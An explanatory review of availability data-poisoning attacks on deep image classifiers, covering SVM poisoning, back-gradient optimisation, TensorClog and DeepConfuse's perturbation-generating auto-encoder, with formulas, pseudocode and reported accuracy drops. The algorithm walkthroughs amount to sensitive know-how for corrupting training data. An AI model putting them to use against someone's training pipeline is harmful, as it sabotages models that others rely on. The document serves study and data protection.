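# Availability poisoning of deep networks, from auto-encoder perturbations to gradient alignment

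## What is an availability poisoning attack, and why are deep networks hard to poison this way?

An availability poisoning attack alters a machine-learning model's training data to lower the model's overall accuracy. In the attacks described here, the attacker changes each training image too slightly for people to notice and leaves its label unchanged. A neural network trained on these images then performs badly on unaltered ones. The name comes from computer security, where a violation of availability means that a system stops working properly for its legitimate users. Some papers use the term "indiscriminate poisoning" instead, and most papers since 2021 call the altered data "unlearnable examples".

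Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) call the two parties the poisoner and the victim in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. The poisoner perturbs the training data, and the victim then trains a new model on it from random weights. The measure of success is clean test accuracy, the share of unmodified, unseen images that the victim's model classifies correctly. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. Common networks reach between 91 and 95% accuracy on it after normal training, and random guessing gives 10%, so reducing a model to chance means removing roughly 80 points of accuracy.

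### Sabotage and protection

Someone might do this for two different reasons, one of which is sabotage. Developers gather training data by scraping the web, and Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, point out that a saboteur can put corrupted samples online and wait for someone to collect them. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, give the example of PDFRate, an online malware detector that let users confirm or dispute its classifications. A malicious user could gradually degrade the detector by submitting false feedback.

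The other reason to poison data is to protect it. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, consider a social media company. Anyone, including competitors, can scrape its users' photographs and train on them, as Clearview AI did to build a face-recognition system. If the company perturbs every photograph before release, the photographs still look normal to people, but a model trained on them performs poorly. The "victim", as the literature calls it, is then whoever took the data without permission. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, distinguish protective use from malicious poisoning mainly by intent, and they warn that the same technique could be used for anti-competitive ends.

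The two uses also differ in how much of the data the poisoner controls. A company that releases its own images can perturb all of them, which a saboteur usually cannot do. Lu and colleagues distinguish attacks that inject new samples into somebody else's training set from attacks that perturb the existing samples. They consider the second kind less realistic as sabotage, because the attacker would need to have broken into the victim's database. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning and its defences, likewise calls control over a large fraction of the training set a very demanding assumption when the data come from many users. Most of the attacks that work on deep networks make this assumption, so they seem more practical for a data owner than for a saboteur, though Lu and colleagues also note the criticism that unlearnable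 examples give their owners a false sense of security.

### Targeted attacks and backdoors

Availability attacks are less well known than targeted and backdoor attacks, both of which leave the model's overall accuracy largely intact. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misclassify a few chosen test images without affecting anything else. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2019) reports success rates of more than 50% for such attacks with only 1% of the training set poisoned. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some of the training images and ties it to a chosen class. If the model reads street signs, a targeted attack could make it mistake one particular stop sign for a speed limit sign, while a backdoor attack could make it mistake any stop sign that bears the trigger, such as a small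 sticker. A developer who checks either model on a clean test set sees nothing wrong. After a successful availability attack, the same check shows very low accuracy, so the developer knows at once that something is wrong, though not necessarily what.

Running many targeted attacks at once does not degrade a deep network's overall performance, even though individual targeted attacks already worked by 2020. Fowl and colleagues explain why in the paper on proprietary data. Some targeted attacks perturb up to 10% of the training data to make the network misclassify a single image, and they often cannot handle more than a handful of targets. They rely on the flexibility of a deep network, which can change its decision boundary around one isolated image without moving the rest. An availability attack has to move the boundary nearly everywhere.

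Poisoning papers also distinguish attacks by whether they change the labels. An attacker who can mislabel training images, for example by labeling frogs as trucks, can do damage without subtle perturbations. An attack that keeps the correct labels is called a clean-label attack. A data owner who releases pictures for people to look at has no use for false labels, and a victim who has people check the labels would catch the false ones.

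### Losses, gradients and the pixel budget

A classification network takes in the pixel values of an image and uses its weights, often millions of adjustable numbers, to compute a probability for each class. Its error during training is usually measured with cross-entropy. If the network gives probability p to the correct class, the loss on that image is −log p. The loss is about 0.1 at p = 0.9, 0.7 at p = 0.5, and 4.6 at p = 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Gradient descent reduces the loss by using its gradient, the list of its derivatives with respect to all the weights. Each derivative is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A training step moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction. A training run consists of thousands of these steps, each on a small batch of images.

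An attacker can apply the same calculus to an image by keeping a trained network's weights fixed, differentiating the loss with respect to the pixel values, and shifting the pixels to increase the loss. The result is an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to a person but that the network gets wrong. Availability poisoning acts before training rather than after it, but it borrows tools from the earlier research on adversarial examples, along with limits on how much an image may change.

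The main limit is the perturbation budget, ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. It is usually set to 8/255. An image file stores each pixel as three whole numbers, for red, green and blue, each from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (full brightness). A budget of 8/255 lets each number move by at most 8 in either direction, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11. Such a change is hard to see, even though a 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,072 of these numbers and all of them can change at once. A limit on the largest single change, rather than on the total, is called an ℓ∞ bound.

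Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to find a strong perturbation inside the budget. It alternates a small gradient step on the pixels with a projection, which moves any value outside the allowed range back to the edge. For example, if each step changes a value by 2, a value that starts at 120 and rises every time reaches its limit of 128 after four steps. The fifth step takes it to 130, and the projection sets it back to 128. Fowl and colleagues observe in the same paper on proprietary data that perturbations made this way usually end with most pixels at the limit.

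How well a poisoner can tailor its perturbations depends on what it knows about the victim. In a white-box attack, the poisoner knows the victim's model and training completely. This is seldom realistic, but it provides a worst case for testing defences. In the grey-box setting of Fowl and colleagues, the poisoner knows the victim's architecture and details such as the optimiser, but not the random initial weights or how the images are batched. In a black-box attack, the poisoner doesn't know the architecture or training routine either, so it computes its perturbations on a surrogate model and relies on them to transfer to whatever model the victim trains.

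### The bilevel problem

With these pieces it is possible to write down what the poisoner wants. Both papers by Fowl and colleagues use essentially the same formulation:

```
maximise over δ in S:   the average, over (x, y) drawn from D, of  L( F(x; θ(δ)), y )

where:                  θ(δ) minimises, over θ,  Σᵢ L( F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ )
```

The second line describes the victim's training. Here xᵢ is the i-th training image, yᵢ is its label, and δᵢ is the perturbation the poisoner adds to it. F is the network and θ its weights, so F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ) is the network's output for the perturbed image. L is the loss, normally cross-entropy. The victim picks the weights that minimize the total loss on the perturbed training set. Those weights depend on the perturbations, which is why the notation is θ(δ).

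The first line gives the poisoner's goal, which is to find the perturbation δ that makes the trained network's loss on clean images as large as possible. D is the source of natural images from which the training set came, x and y are a fresh, clean image and its label, and S is the set of permitted perturbations, for instance all those with no change above 8/255. Nobody can average over all natural images, so in practice a poisoner measures the loss on a set of clean images that it holds. Optimisation theorists call this a bilevel problem, because one optimisation sits inside another. Lu and colleagues describe it as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader, here the poisoner, moves first and has to foresee the follower's best reply.

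The obvious plan is gradient ascent: find out how the clean loss changes with each entry of δ, and adjust. But δ does not appear in the clean loss at all. The images there are unperturbed, and the perturbations act only by way of the weights. If one treats the weights as fixed and differentiates, every derivative is zero. The chain rule gives the correct expression,

```
d(clean loss)/dδ  =  d(clean loss)/dθ  ×  dθ/dδ
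```

and the first factor is easy to get, since it is an ordinary gradient of the kind used in training. The second factor is the trouble. It expresses how the weights at the end of training would differ if one pixel of one training image had been slightly brighter. For CIFAR-10 there are 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, such pixel values.

To see what dθ/dδ involves, take one step of gradient descent with step size η:

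```
θ(t+1)  =  θ(t)  −  η · ∇L( θ(t), δ )
```

The new weights depend on δ directly, because the gradient comes from perturbed images, and indirectly, because θ(t) already carries the effect of δ from all the earlier steps. An exact derivative must follow both routes back through every step to the start, which is called unrolling the training run. Fifty passes over CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 images take about 19,500 steps. ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, has about 11 million weights, or 44 megabytes, so storing the weights at every step takes around 860 gigabytes, not counting the intermediate results inside each step. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, put the storage for the naive method at terabytes even for MNIST, a toy dataset of small greyscale handwritten digits. All of this produces a single gradient, after which the poisoner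 changes δ a little and has to train again, perhaps hundreds of times.

A more basic difficulty would remain even with unlimited memory. The loss of a deep network has many minima, and the one that training reaches depends on the random initial weights and the order of the images. The same δ can therefore lead to many different sets of weights θ(δ). Even if a poisoner computes the exact gradient for its own simulated run, that gradient may not fit the victim's run.

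### Using the known optimum of a support vector machine

Early attacks avoided the unrolling by targeting models whose trained state satisfies simple equations. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest possible margin. Its training problem is convex, so any minimum that training finds is global. Only some of the training points, the support vectors, determine the boundary.

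Their attack inserts one new point into the training set. The point starts as a copy of an existing example with its label flipped, and gradient ascent then moves it to increase the SVM's loss on a validation set. The gradient is derived from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which an optimal SVM must satisfy. When the attack point moves slightly, the SVM's solution must change so that these conditions still hold, and solving a small linear system gives this change. The attack doesn't need to differentiate through the training steps, because the gradient depends only on the final solution. The calculation is valid as long as the same points remain support vectors, so the attack takes many small steps and updates the SVM after each one.

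Biggio and colleagues tested this on pairs of MNIST digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0) with a training set of 100 images. In the runs they show, a single attack point raised the classification error from between 2 and 5% to between 15 and 20%, much more than a randomly flipped label did. The attack images came to resemble the class they were labelled as; the foot of the 7, for example, straightened until it looked more like a 1. The effect is striking for one image in a hundred, but the attacker knew the learning algorithm and the training data, and could attach a false label. Biggio and colleagues call this need to control labels an important practical limitation.

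The same idea applies, in principle, to any model trained to an exact minimum of its loss. The training gradient is zero at a minimum, and it must remain zero when a training point moves. Finding dθ/dδ from this condition requires solving a system that contains the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. With p weights, the matrix has p² entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to p³. For a convolutional network (the standard type for images) with 450,000 weights, which is small by today's standards, the matrix would fill about 800 gigabytes. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe shortcuts that avoid writing out the matrix, but these still require the victim's training to reach the minimum accurately, and people who train deep networks usually stop long before that.

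### Running the training backwards

Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore gave up the exact minimum and replaced the victim's full training with a short run of T gradient steps, between 60 and 200 in their reported settings, which they differentiated through. To save memory, they reconstructed the intermediate weights instead of storing them, using a method that others had devised for tuning the settings of learning algorithms. A gradient step subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights, so adding it back should recover the previous weights. Their algorithm, back-gradient optimisation, starts with the final weights and computes how the validation loss responds to them. It then works backwards through the run. At each step it adds the poisoned point's influence on the loss through that update to a running total, carries the sensitivity of the loss back one step, and undoes the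 update. The final total is the gradient that the poisoner needs, and the computation grows only in proportion to T.

Undoing a step exactly requires the gradient at the earlier weights, but the algorithm has yet to recover those weights, so it uses the gradient at the later weights instead. The two gradients are close when the steps are small. Engstrom and colleagues class even plain stochastic gradient descent as non-reversible, and add that rounding errors cause problems where reversal is possible.

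The attack worked well on small models. An attacker who controlled 15% of the training data and had full knowledge of the system could push the error of two linear spam filters up to 30%, and that of a neural network with one layer of ten hidden neurons up to 25%. Muñoz-González and colleagues then tried the convolutional network of 450,000 weights mentioned above, on the digits 1, 5 and 6. They put 10 poisoned images into a training set of 1,000, on each of five random splits of the data, and the error rose by an amount they do not consider significant. Ten poisoned images crafted against logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, raised that model's error from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%. Images crafted against logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network.

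Fowl and colleagues, in the paper on adversarial examples, later described the method as ineffective against deep networks. The original finding is narrower. Muñoz-González and colleagues tested a very small dose, ten images in a thousand, on the easy task of telling three digits apart, and concluded only that deep networks seemed more resilient in this simple case. They listed the lack of a wider evaluation as the main limitation of their work. The same dose did work against the linear model, however, so its size cannot be the whole explanation. The short simulated training run probably also matters, because a gradient taken through the first hundred or so steps may not point the right way for a network that trains for thousands more. Their experiment does not separate this cause from others.

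Eight years later, Engstrom and colleagues computed exact gradients through complete training runs. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves the state of training at a few points and reruns the stretches in between as needed. The memory and the extra computing time both grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a run of 20,000 steps, this can mean keeping some 30 saved states instead of 20,000, with each gradient taking about as much computation as 15 training runs. But the gradients were of little use at first. With ordinary training routines they were often infinite, because the final loss responds too erratically to small changes in the set-up. The researchers had to redesign the training routine to make this response smoother. A poisoner can do the same in the run it simulates, but cannot change how the victim trains.

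With both repairs in place, the attack lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack of the same kind had only lowered it to 91%. It corrupted 2.5% of the samples and could also change labels, as a saboteur might, so the result is not directly comparable with attacks that perturb every image invisibly and keep the labels. It does show that unrolling can work on a deep network, though it took a complicated method.

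### Making the gradients vanish

*TensorClog* (Shen, Zhu and Ma, 2019) looks for perturbations that bring the training gradient close to zero. Gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so with these perturbations the weights hardly move and the network learns little. This avoids the bilevel problem, because the method doesn't need to predict where training would end. The stated purpose was to protect privacy, since companies have less reason to collect people's data without permission if models trained on it perform badly.

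Shen and colleagues report that their method raised test error on CIFAR-10 by 272% and final training loss by 300%. The poisoned images scored 0.9905 on SSIM, an index of structural similarity on which identical images score 1. The percentages are relative, which makes the damage sound larger than it is. If a network normally misclassifies 7 images in 100, a 272% increase means it misclassifies 26 and still gets 74 right.

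According to Fowl and colleagues, TensorClog was primarily a white-box attack on transfer learning. In transfer learning, the victim takes an already trained network, freezes most of it as a feature extractor (a fixed function that turns an image into a list of descriptive numbers), and trains only a new final part on its own data. A poisoner who knows the extractor knows most of the victim's weights, and can design perturbations in advance that make the victim's gradients tiny. This is harder when the victim trains from scratch, because all the weights start at random values and keep changing, and a perturbation that gives a tiny gradient at one setting of the weights may give a large one at the next.

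Fowl and colleagues tested this in the paper on proprietary data. They implemented TensorClog's objective in their own procedure, with a budget of 8/255, and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on the perturbed CIFAR-10 images. Clean test accuracy was 84.24%, compared with 93.16% without any perturbation and 90.52% with random noise of the same size. TensorClog lowered accuracy by about 9 points, while random noise alone lowered it by nearly 3. This is close to useless for a data owner, since a competitor could accept a model that is 84% accurate.

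This figure calls for some caution because it comes from a rival team, which re-implemented the method for a setting it was not made for. The same 84.24% appears in that team's paper on adversarial examples, next to the same 90.52% for random noise but a different figure for clean training (94.56%), so it is most likely one measurement printed twice and not a replication. I have found no reason to think it is far off, since a vanishing gradient at one set of weights does little to constrain the rest of a training run.

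Fowl and colleagues believed TensorClog was the only earlier indiscriminate attack shown to work on modern deep networks. They had overlooked an attack from the same year as TensorClog, which trained an auto-encoder against a simulated victim to produce the perturbations.

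## How does the auto-encoder attack learn its perturbations?

*Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019) introduced the attack that Fowl and colleagues had overlooked, and named it DeepConfuse. The poisoner trains a second neural network, the generator, to take in an image and output a perturbation for it, rather than searching for 154 million individual pixel changes. The poisoner trains the generator against a stand-in for the victim, a classifier that is itself trained from scratch hundreds of times on the perturbed images.

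Feng and colleagues wanted to change every training sample as little as possible. They did not regard this as data poisoning, because they thought poisoning research tries to change as few samples as possible. They intended the method to protect data. An organisation might want to release internal data for peer assessment or academic research without letting the recipients build a working model from it. The user of a surveillance camera could perturb the stored pictures in case somebody steals them.

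### A network that outputs perturbations

An auto-encoder consists of an encoder, which reduces an image to a smaller set of numbers, and a decoder, which expands those numbers back to the image's original size. People usually train auto-encoders to reproduce their input, but DeepConfuse trains one to output a perturbation. For MNIST and ImageNet, the encoder and decoder each have four convolutional layers. For CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues used a U-Net, a larger encoder-decoder with direct links between matching encoder and decoder layers.

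The generator's last layer keeps every perturbation inside the budget:

```
G(x; ξ)  =  ε · tanh( h(x; ξ) )
```

Here x is the image, ξ is the generator's weights, and h is the raw output of the decoder. Tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. With a budget of 8/255, a raw output of 0 leaves a pixel value unchanged, 0.5 moves it by 3.7 brightness levels, and 3 moves it by 7.96. The generator's output therefore always stays within the allowed range, so it doesn't need the step in projected gradient descent that pulls pixels back when they leave that range. Tanh is also smooth, so gradients pass through it to the generator's weights.

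The generator receives only the image, not the label, so any difference between the patterns it adds to frogs and to trucks must come from the images themselves. After training, it can perturb a new image in a single pass, with no further optimisation, as the camera example requires. Lu and colleagues later used a generator network in an attack that injects new samples, also for speed. Many earlier attacks optimise poisoned points one at a time, while a network can produce tens of thousands together.

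### The objective

The generator's training problem is the bilevel problem from the previous section, with the generator's weights ξ in place of the individual perturbations:

```
maximise over ξ:   Σ L( F(x; θ*(ξ)), y )

where:             θ*(ξ) minimises, over θ,  Σ L( F(x + G(x; ξ); θ), y )
```

Each setting of ξ produces one perturbed dataset, and training on it produces one classifier, with weights θ*(ξ). Both sums run over the same training set, but only the one in the second line includes the perturbations. The poisoner therefore assumes that a classifier that fails on clean versions of its training images will also fail on clean test images.

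The poisoner still needs to know how changing the perturbations affects the trained weights. Feng and colleagues replace the exact minimum in the second line with gradient descent steps and differentiate through only one step at a time.

### Why simple alternation fails

Feng and colleagues report that neither the classifier nor the generator converges in practice under the simplest training scheme, which alternates their updates. The classifier takes one step on perturbed images, then the generator takes one step to raise the classifier's loss on clean images.

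They do not analyse the cause, but one problem is that alternating steps change the dataset every time the generator is updated, while a real victim trains on a single fixed dataset. After 1,000 steps, the classifier has trained on 1,000 slightly different sets of perturbations, so its weights are not what any one of those sets would have produced. The generator therefore gets its feedback from a classifier that no victim would end up with.

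Generative adversarial networks (GANs) also train two networks against each other, one to produce artificial images and the other to tell them from real ones. GANs have a reputation for unstable training, and Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, blame DeepConfuse's convergence problems on its resemblance to a GAN. Feng and colleagues consider their own problem much harder than a GAN's. A GAN's loss depends directly on the generated image, which is fed into the opposing network, whereas a DeepConfuse perturbation never appears in the clean loss.

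DeepConfuse stabilises its training with an idea from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. In Q-learning, a common method, a network learns to predict future rewards partly from its own earlier predictions, so its training targets change whenever the network changes. Researchers stabilise this by computing the targets with a separate copy of the network that they update only occasionally. DeepConfuse similarly keeps the generator fixed for a whole simulated training run.

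### Algorithm 1, line by line

Written in the notation used above, and with the lines renumbered, the procedure is:

```
 1  ξ ← random weights
 2  repeat T times:
 3      θ(0) ← random weights;  record ← empty list
 4      for i = 0, 1, 2, ... :                       (train the classifier)
 5          draw a batch (x, y) of training images
 6          add ( θ(i), x, y ) to the record
 7          θ(i+1) ← θ(i) − α · ∇θ L( F(x + G(x; ξ); θ(i)), y )
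 8      for i = 0, 1, 2, ... :                       (train the generator)
 9          fetch ( θ(i), x, y ) from the record
10          θ′ ← θ(i) − α · ∇θ L( F(x + G(x; ξ); θ(i)), y )
11          ξ  ← ξ + β · ∇ξ L( F(x; θ′), y )
12  return ξ
```

Line 1 gives the generator random weights, so its first perturbations are arbitrary. Line 2 starts the outer loop, and Feng and colleagues call each of its 500 passes a trial. Line 3 starts each trial with a new classifier that also has random weights.

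Lines 4 to 7 simulate the victim's training. The classifier trains on perturbed images with their correct labels, using step size α, while the generator stays fixed. This is ordinary training except that line 6 saves the classifier's current weights and the current batch before each step. When the loop ends, the poisoner has a record of the whole run, called the trajectory.

Lines 8 to 11 replay that record. Line 9 restores the classifier to its weights at step i. Line 10 repeats the training step from there, this time tracking how the new weights θ′ depend on the generator's weights ξ. Line 11 computes the updated classifier's loss on clean images and shifts ξ, with step size β, in the direction that raises it. This is gradient ascent, so the update has a plus sign instead of the minus used in ordinary training.

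Feng and colleagues call line 10 a pseudo-update because the loop discards its result, θ′, at step i + 1 and fetches the recorded weights θ(i+1) instead. The generator changes during the replay, so the later pseudo-updates use perturbations that differ somewhat from those that produced the recorded weights. The next trial removes this mismatch by training a new classifier on the new perturbations.

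### What the pseudo-update measures

The chain rule shows what line 11 does. The clean images on that line contain no perturbation, so ξ can affect the loss only through θ′, and θ′ depends on ξ only through the gradient subtracted on line 10. The derivative is therefore

```
∇ξ L( F(x; θ′), y )  =  −α · ∇ξ [ g_clean · g_poisoned(ξ) ]
```

where g_poisoned(ξ) is the training gradient on the perturbed batch at θ(i), and g_clean is the gradient of the clean loss at θ′, which the differentiation on the right treats as a constant. The dot between them is the dot product, which multiplies matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. It is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when they point in opposing directions.

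Because of the minus sign, the generator raises the clean loss by lowering this product. In normal training the product is usually positive, so a step that lowers the loss on one batch also lowers it on other images. If the generator can make the product negative, each step that lowers the victim's loss on the perturbed images raises its loss on clean ones. DeepConfuse can therefore leave the training gradient large and change its direction, whereas TensorClog shrinks it.

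An example with a single weight shows how this can happen. Suppose a model multiplies its one-pixel input by a weight θ, and the clean input and correct output are both 1, so the best weight is 1. The current weight is 0.8, the loss is half the squared error, and the step size is 0.1. On the clean input, the model outputs 0.8, which is too low, so a training step raises the weight to 0.82. If the input is changed to 1.3, the model outputs 1.04, which is too high, so the step lowers the weight to about 0.795. The label is correct and the step reduces the error on the perturbed input, but the clean loss rises from 0.0200 to about 0.0211. A step on the clean input would have lowered it to 0.0162.

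The shortcut reduces accuracy because it ignores how the recorded weights θ(i) depend on the perturbations through all the steps before step i. The algorithm therefore does not count damage that a perturbation causes only after hundreds of steps. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published *Learning to Confuse* in 2019, called the method a heuristic for a computationally demanding bilevel problem, but an efficient one that finds good solutions.

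The repetition makes up for some of what the shortcut loses. The generator trains against classifiers at every stage of training, from 500 different random initializations, so it probably does not learn perturbations that depend on one particular set of initial weights.

### Avoiding the stored trajectory

Algorithm 1 saves a full copy of the classifier's weights at every step. The classifier that Feng and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 has roughly 390,000 weights in its convolutional layers, which take up 1.6 megabytes. One pass over the training set in batches of 64 takes 782 steps, so each pass adds about 1.2 gigabytes of saved weights.

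Algorithm 2 avoids this by using two copies of the generator. One copy, G, stays fixed during the trial and perturbs the images on which the classifier trains. The other, G′, does the learning:

```
start of a trial:   G′ ← copy of G
each step i:        θ′ ← pseudo-update of θ(i), with images perturbed by G′
                    change G′ to raise the clean loss at θ′
                    θ(i+1) ← real update of θ(i), with images perturbed by G
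end of the trial:   G ← G′
```

The poisoner can merge the two loops of Algorithm 1 into one. At step i the classifier's weights are already in memory, so the poisoner can use them for the pseudo-update before the real update overwrites them. The classifier still trains on the output of a fixed generator, and the learning copy goes through the same changes as in the replay, so the two algorithms produce the same generator if they start with the same weights and use the same batches. Merging the loops saves memory, but training still takes days on a single graphics processor.

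### How far accuracy fell

Feng and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For larger images, they took two classes, bulbuls (a family of songbirds) and jellyfish, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This subset has 2,600 colour images of 224 by 224 pixels for training and only 100 for testing.

The imaginary victims were small networks. The one for MNIST had two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 500 hidden units, and the one for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had five convolutional layers. After training the generator, Feng and colleagues perturbed the entire training set, trained a classifier of the same design on it, and measured its accuracy on clean test images. They ran each experiment ten times, and the table gives the mean and standard deviation.

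| Dataset | Budget ε | Chance | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after perturbed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 10% | 99.32 ± 0.05% | 0.25 ± 0.04% |
| ImageNet, two classes | 0.1 | 50% | 88.5 ± 2.32% | 54.2 ± 11.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.032 | 10% | 77.28 ± 0.17% | 28.77 ± 2.80% |

The perturbation budgets differ a lot between datasets. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.032 is almost exactly the usual 8/255. The ImageNet budget of 0.1 allows a change of about 25 brightness levels out of 255, and the MNIST budget of 0.3 allows about 76, enough to turn a black background pixel visibly grey. The most dramatic result in the table, on MNIST, therefore comes from perturbations that are hard to call imperceptible.

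The CIFAR-10 result is more relevant to hidden perturbations. The attack lowered accuracy by 48.5 percentage points, far more than the 9 that Fowl and colleagues measured for TensorClog, although the two attacks were tested on different networks. The five-layer classifier is weaker than common networks, with 77% accuracy on clean data. After the attack, it was still about 19 points more accurate than guessing.

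On the ImageNet pair, the average accuracy of 54.2% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. With 100 test images, a guessing classifier's accuracy would vary by about 5 points by chance. In the notes published with their code, Feng and colleagues warn that this result has a large variance and advise running the test several times with different random seeds. The standard deviation across the ten runs was 11 points, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier had learned a little or nothing.

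Two of the NeurIPS reviewers wanted a comparison with other attacks. Feng and colleagues had compared DeepConfuse only with random label flipping, in a test where they perturbed just part of the training data. On CIFAR-10, random noise had little effect in Fowl and colleagues' test, so the size of the perturbations cannot explain the fall in accuracy. There is no such test for MNIST with perturbations of up to 0.3.

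The released code also perturbs the CIFAR-10 validation images, which a developer sets aside to check progress during training. Only the test images are clean. Someone who scraped a protected dataset and had no other images of the same kind would likewise check the model on perturbed images, where the damage may not show.

### Worse than guessing

The MNIST classifier got 0.25% of the test images right (about 25 out of 10,000). A classifier that had learned nothing would have got about 1,000 right. To score this far below chance, the MNIST classifier must have learned to tell the digits apart to some extent and systematically attached the wrong labels to them.

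DeepConfuse maximises the classifier's loss on clean data, which rewards confident errors much more than uniform guesses. A classifier that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 has a loss of −log 0.1, or about 2.3 per image. If it gives the correct digit a probability of only 0.0001, its loss is about 9.2. On CIFAR-10, with about a tenth of the MNIST perturbation budget and more varied images, the same objective did not reduce accuracy even to chance.

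Feng and colleagues also tried to choose which errors the victim would make. For this they define a rule η that assigns a wrong label to each correct one, and they change the generator's objective to

```
minimise over ξ:   Σ L( F(x; θ*(ξ)), η(y) )
```

The classifier still trains on perturbed images with their correct labels y, but the generator is now trained to lower the trained classifier's loss on clean images, computed with η(y) as the label. The algorithm changes only on the line that updates the generator, where η(y) replaces y and gradient descent replaces gradient ascent.

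They tested this variant on MNIST with a rule that shifts every digit by one, so the classifier was meant to label a 1 as a 2 and a 9 as a 0. Accuracy fell to 1.48%. The classifier predicted the chosen wrong digit for 79.7% of test images and some other wrong digit for about 19%. Unlike targeted poisoning, which redirects a few selected images, this attack redirected most of the test set without changing any training labels.

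Before the change of objective, 0.00% of predictions matched the shifted digit. This figure appears to come from the ordinary attack. If so, it is more evidence that the ordinary attack caused systematic errors, because errors spread evenly over the nine wrong digits would have matched the shifted digit about 11% of the time.

Predictable errors may be more useful to a saboteur than random ones, but they protect a data owner less well. A victim who noticed the shift could subtract one from every answer and have a classifier that is right 79.7% of the time. The ordinary attack might allow a similar repair if it mostly turns each digit into one particular other digit. A small number of clean, labelled images would be enough to find out which digit replaces which.

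### A threshold in the budget

Feng and colleagues repeated the MNIST attack with budgets from 0 to 0.3 in steps of 0.05. Accuracy dropped suddenly once ε exceeded 0.15, which is about 38 brightness levels. Other researchers had proved a limit on how many errors adversarial examples can cause at a budget of 0.10, and Feng and colleagues suspect the drop is related. The connection is loose, since such guarantees cover changes to the test images, not the training images.

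The threshold matters to anyone who wants to make the perturbations less visible, because halving the budget on MNIST from 0.3 to 0.15 removes most of the protection. The paper does not include the same test on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so it is unclear whether colour photographs have such a threshold or where it would lie.

### Other victims

To test the black-box case, Feng and colleagues trained other classifiers on the same perturbed images. On MNIST they halved and doubled the size of the original network, and also tried a random forest of 300 decision trees and an SVM with a curved decision boundary. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet they used VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, which are convolutional networks much deeper than the imaginary victim. All of these classifiers did badly on clean test images, but the paper gives the results only as bar charts, without exact figures.

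The damage to the random forest is the most surprising of these results, because a random forest does not train by gradient descent and the reasoning about opposing gradients does not apply to it. Muñoz-González and colleagues had found that images poisoned against logistic regression did not harm a convolutional network, but here perturbations made against a convolutional network damaged models of a completely different type. The generator must have added something to the images that many learning methods pick up.

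Feng and colleagues found one clue when, at a NeurIPS reviewer's suggestion, they plotted the weights of a linear SVM trained on the perturbed digits. The weights of a normally trained SVM look like rough templates of the digits. After training on the perturbed digits, the weights pointed in the opposite direction and were heavily concentrated in the corners of the image. Handwritten digits seldom reach the corners, so a clean image contains almost no information for a classifier that relies on them.

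Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, probably do not provide independent evidence that DeepConfuse transfers to deeper networks. They list an accuracy of 28.77% for DeepConfuse in a comparison of attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Feng and colleagues reported the same figure for their own five-layer classifier. Two different networks are unlikely to agree that closely, so Yu and colleagues probably copied the number from the original paper.

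### A weaker result from another team

Yuan and Wu reran the attack, as a baseline for their own, and found it much weaker. They used the same three datasets and nearly the same budgets. Their imaginary victim was a network with two convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and the real victim had the same architecture with new random weights. Training on the perturbed images lowered accuracy, averaged over five runs, from 99.49% to 46.21% on MNIST and from 78.12% to 44.84% on CIFAR-10. On the ImageNet pair it fell only from 96% to 93%.

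A team with a competing method has little reason to tune its baselines carefully. Yuan and Wu also made changes that could have affected the results: they trained the victims with squared error instead of cross-entropy, stopped training early to prevent overfitting, and held out 15% of the training images for validation. They say that they otherwise followed the original paper, and that using the same architecture for both victims favoured DeepConfuse over their own attack. The gap on ImageNet, between 93% and 54.2%, is too large to be explained by the small size of the test set, which had 100 images.

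Feng and colleagues also trained a fully connected network on the MNIST data perturbed to attack the convolutional one. Its accuracy fell from 96.26% to 15.48%, so the perturbations did less damage to an unfamiliar architecture than to the one the generator had trained against, but still made it fail on most images. That supports the claim that DeepConfuse transfers. The near-total failure on MNIST is a less secure result, and it may depend on the classifier and training routine they chose.

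## What does the auto-encoder attack cost, and what must the attacker know?

DeepConfuse requires complete knowledge of an imaginary classifier, which the attacker designs and trains, but not of the victim's classifier. Each pseudo-update requires the imaginary classifier's weights, loss function and step size. The attacker also needs the whole clean training set, with labels, before starting. The attack can still work if the victim trains a different network, or even a random forest.

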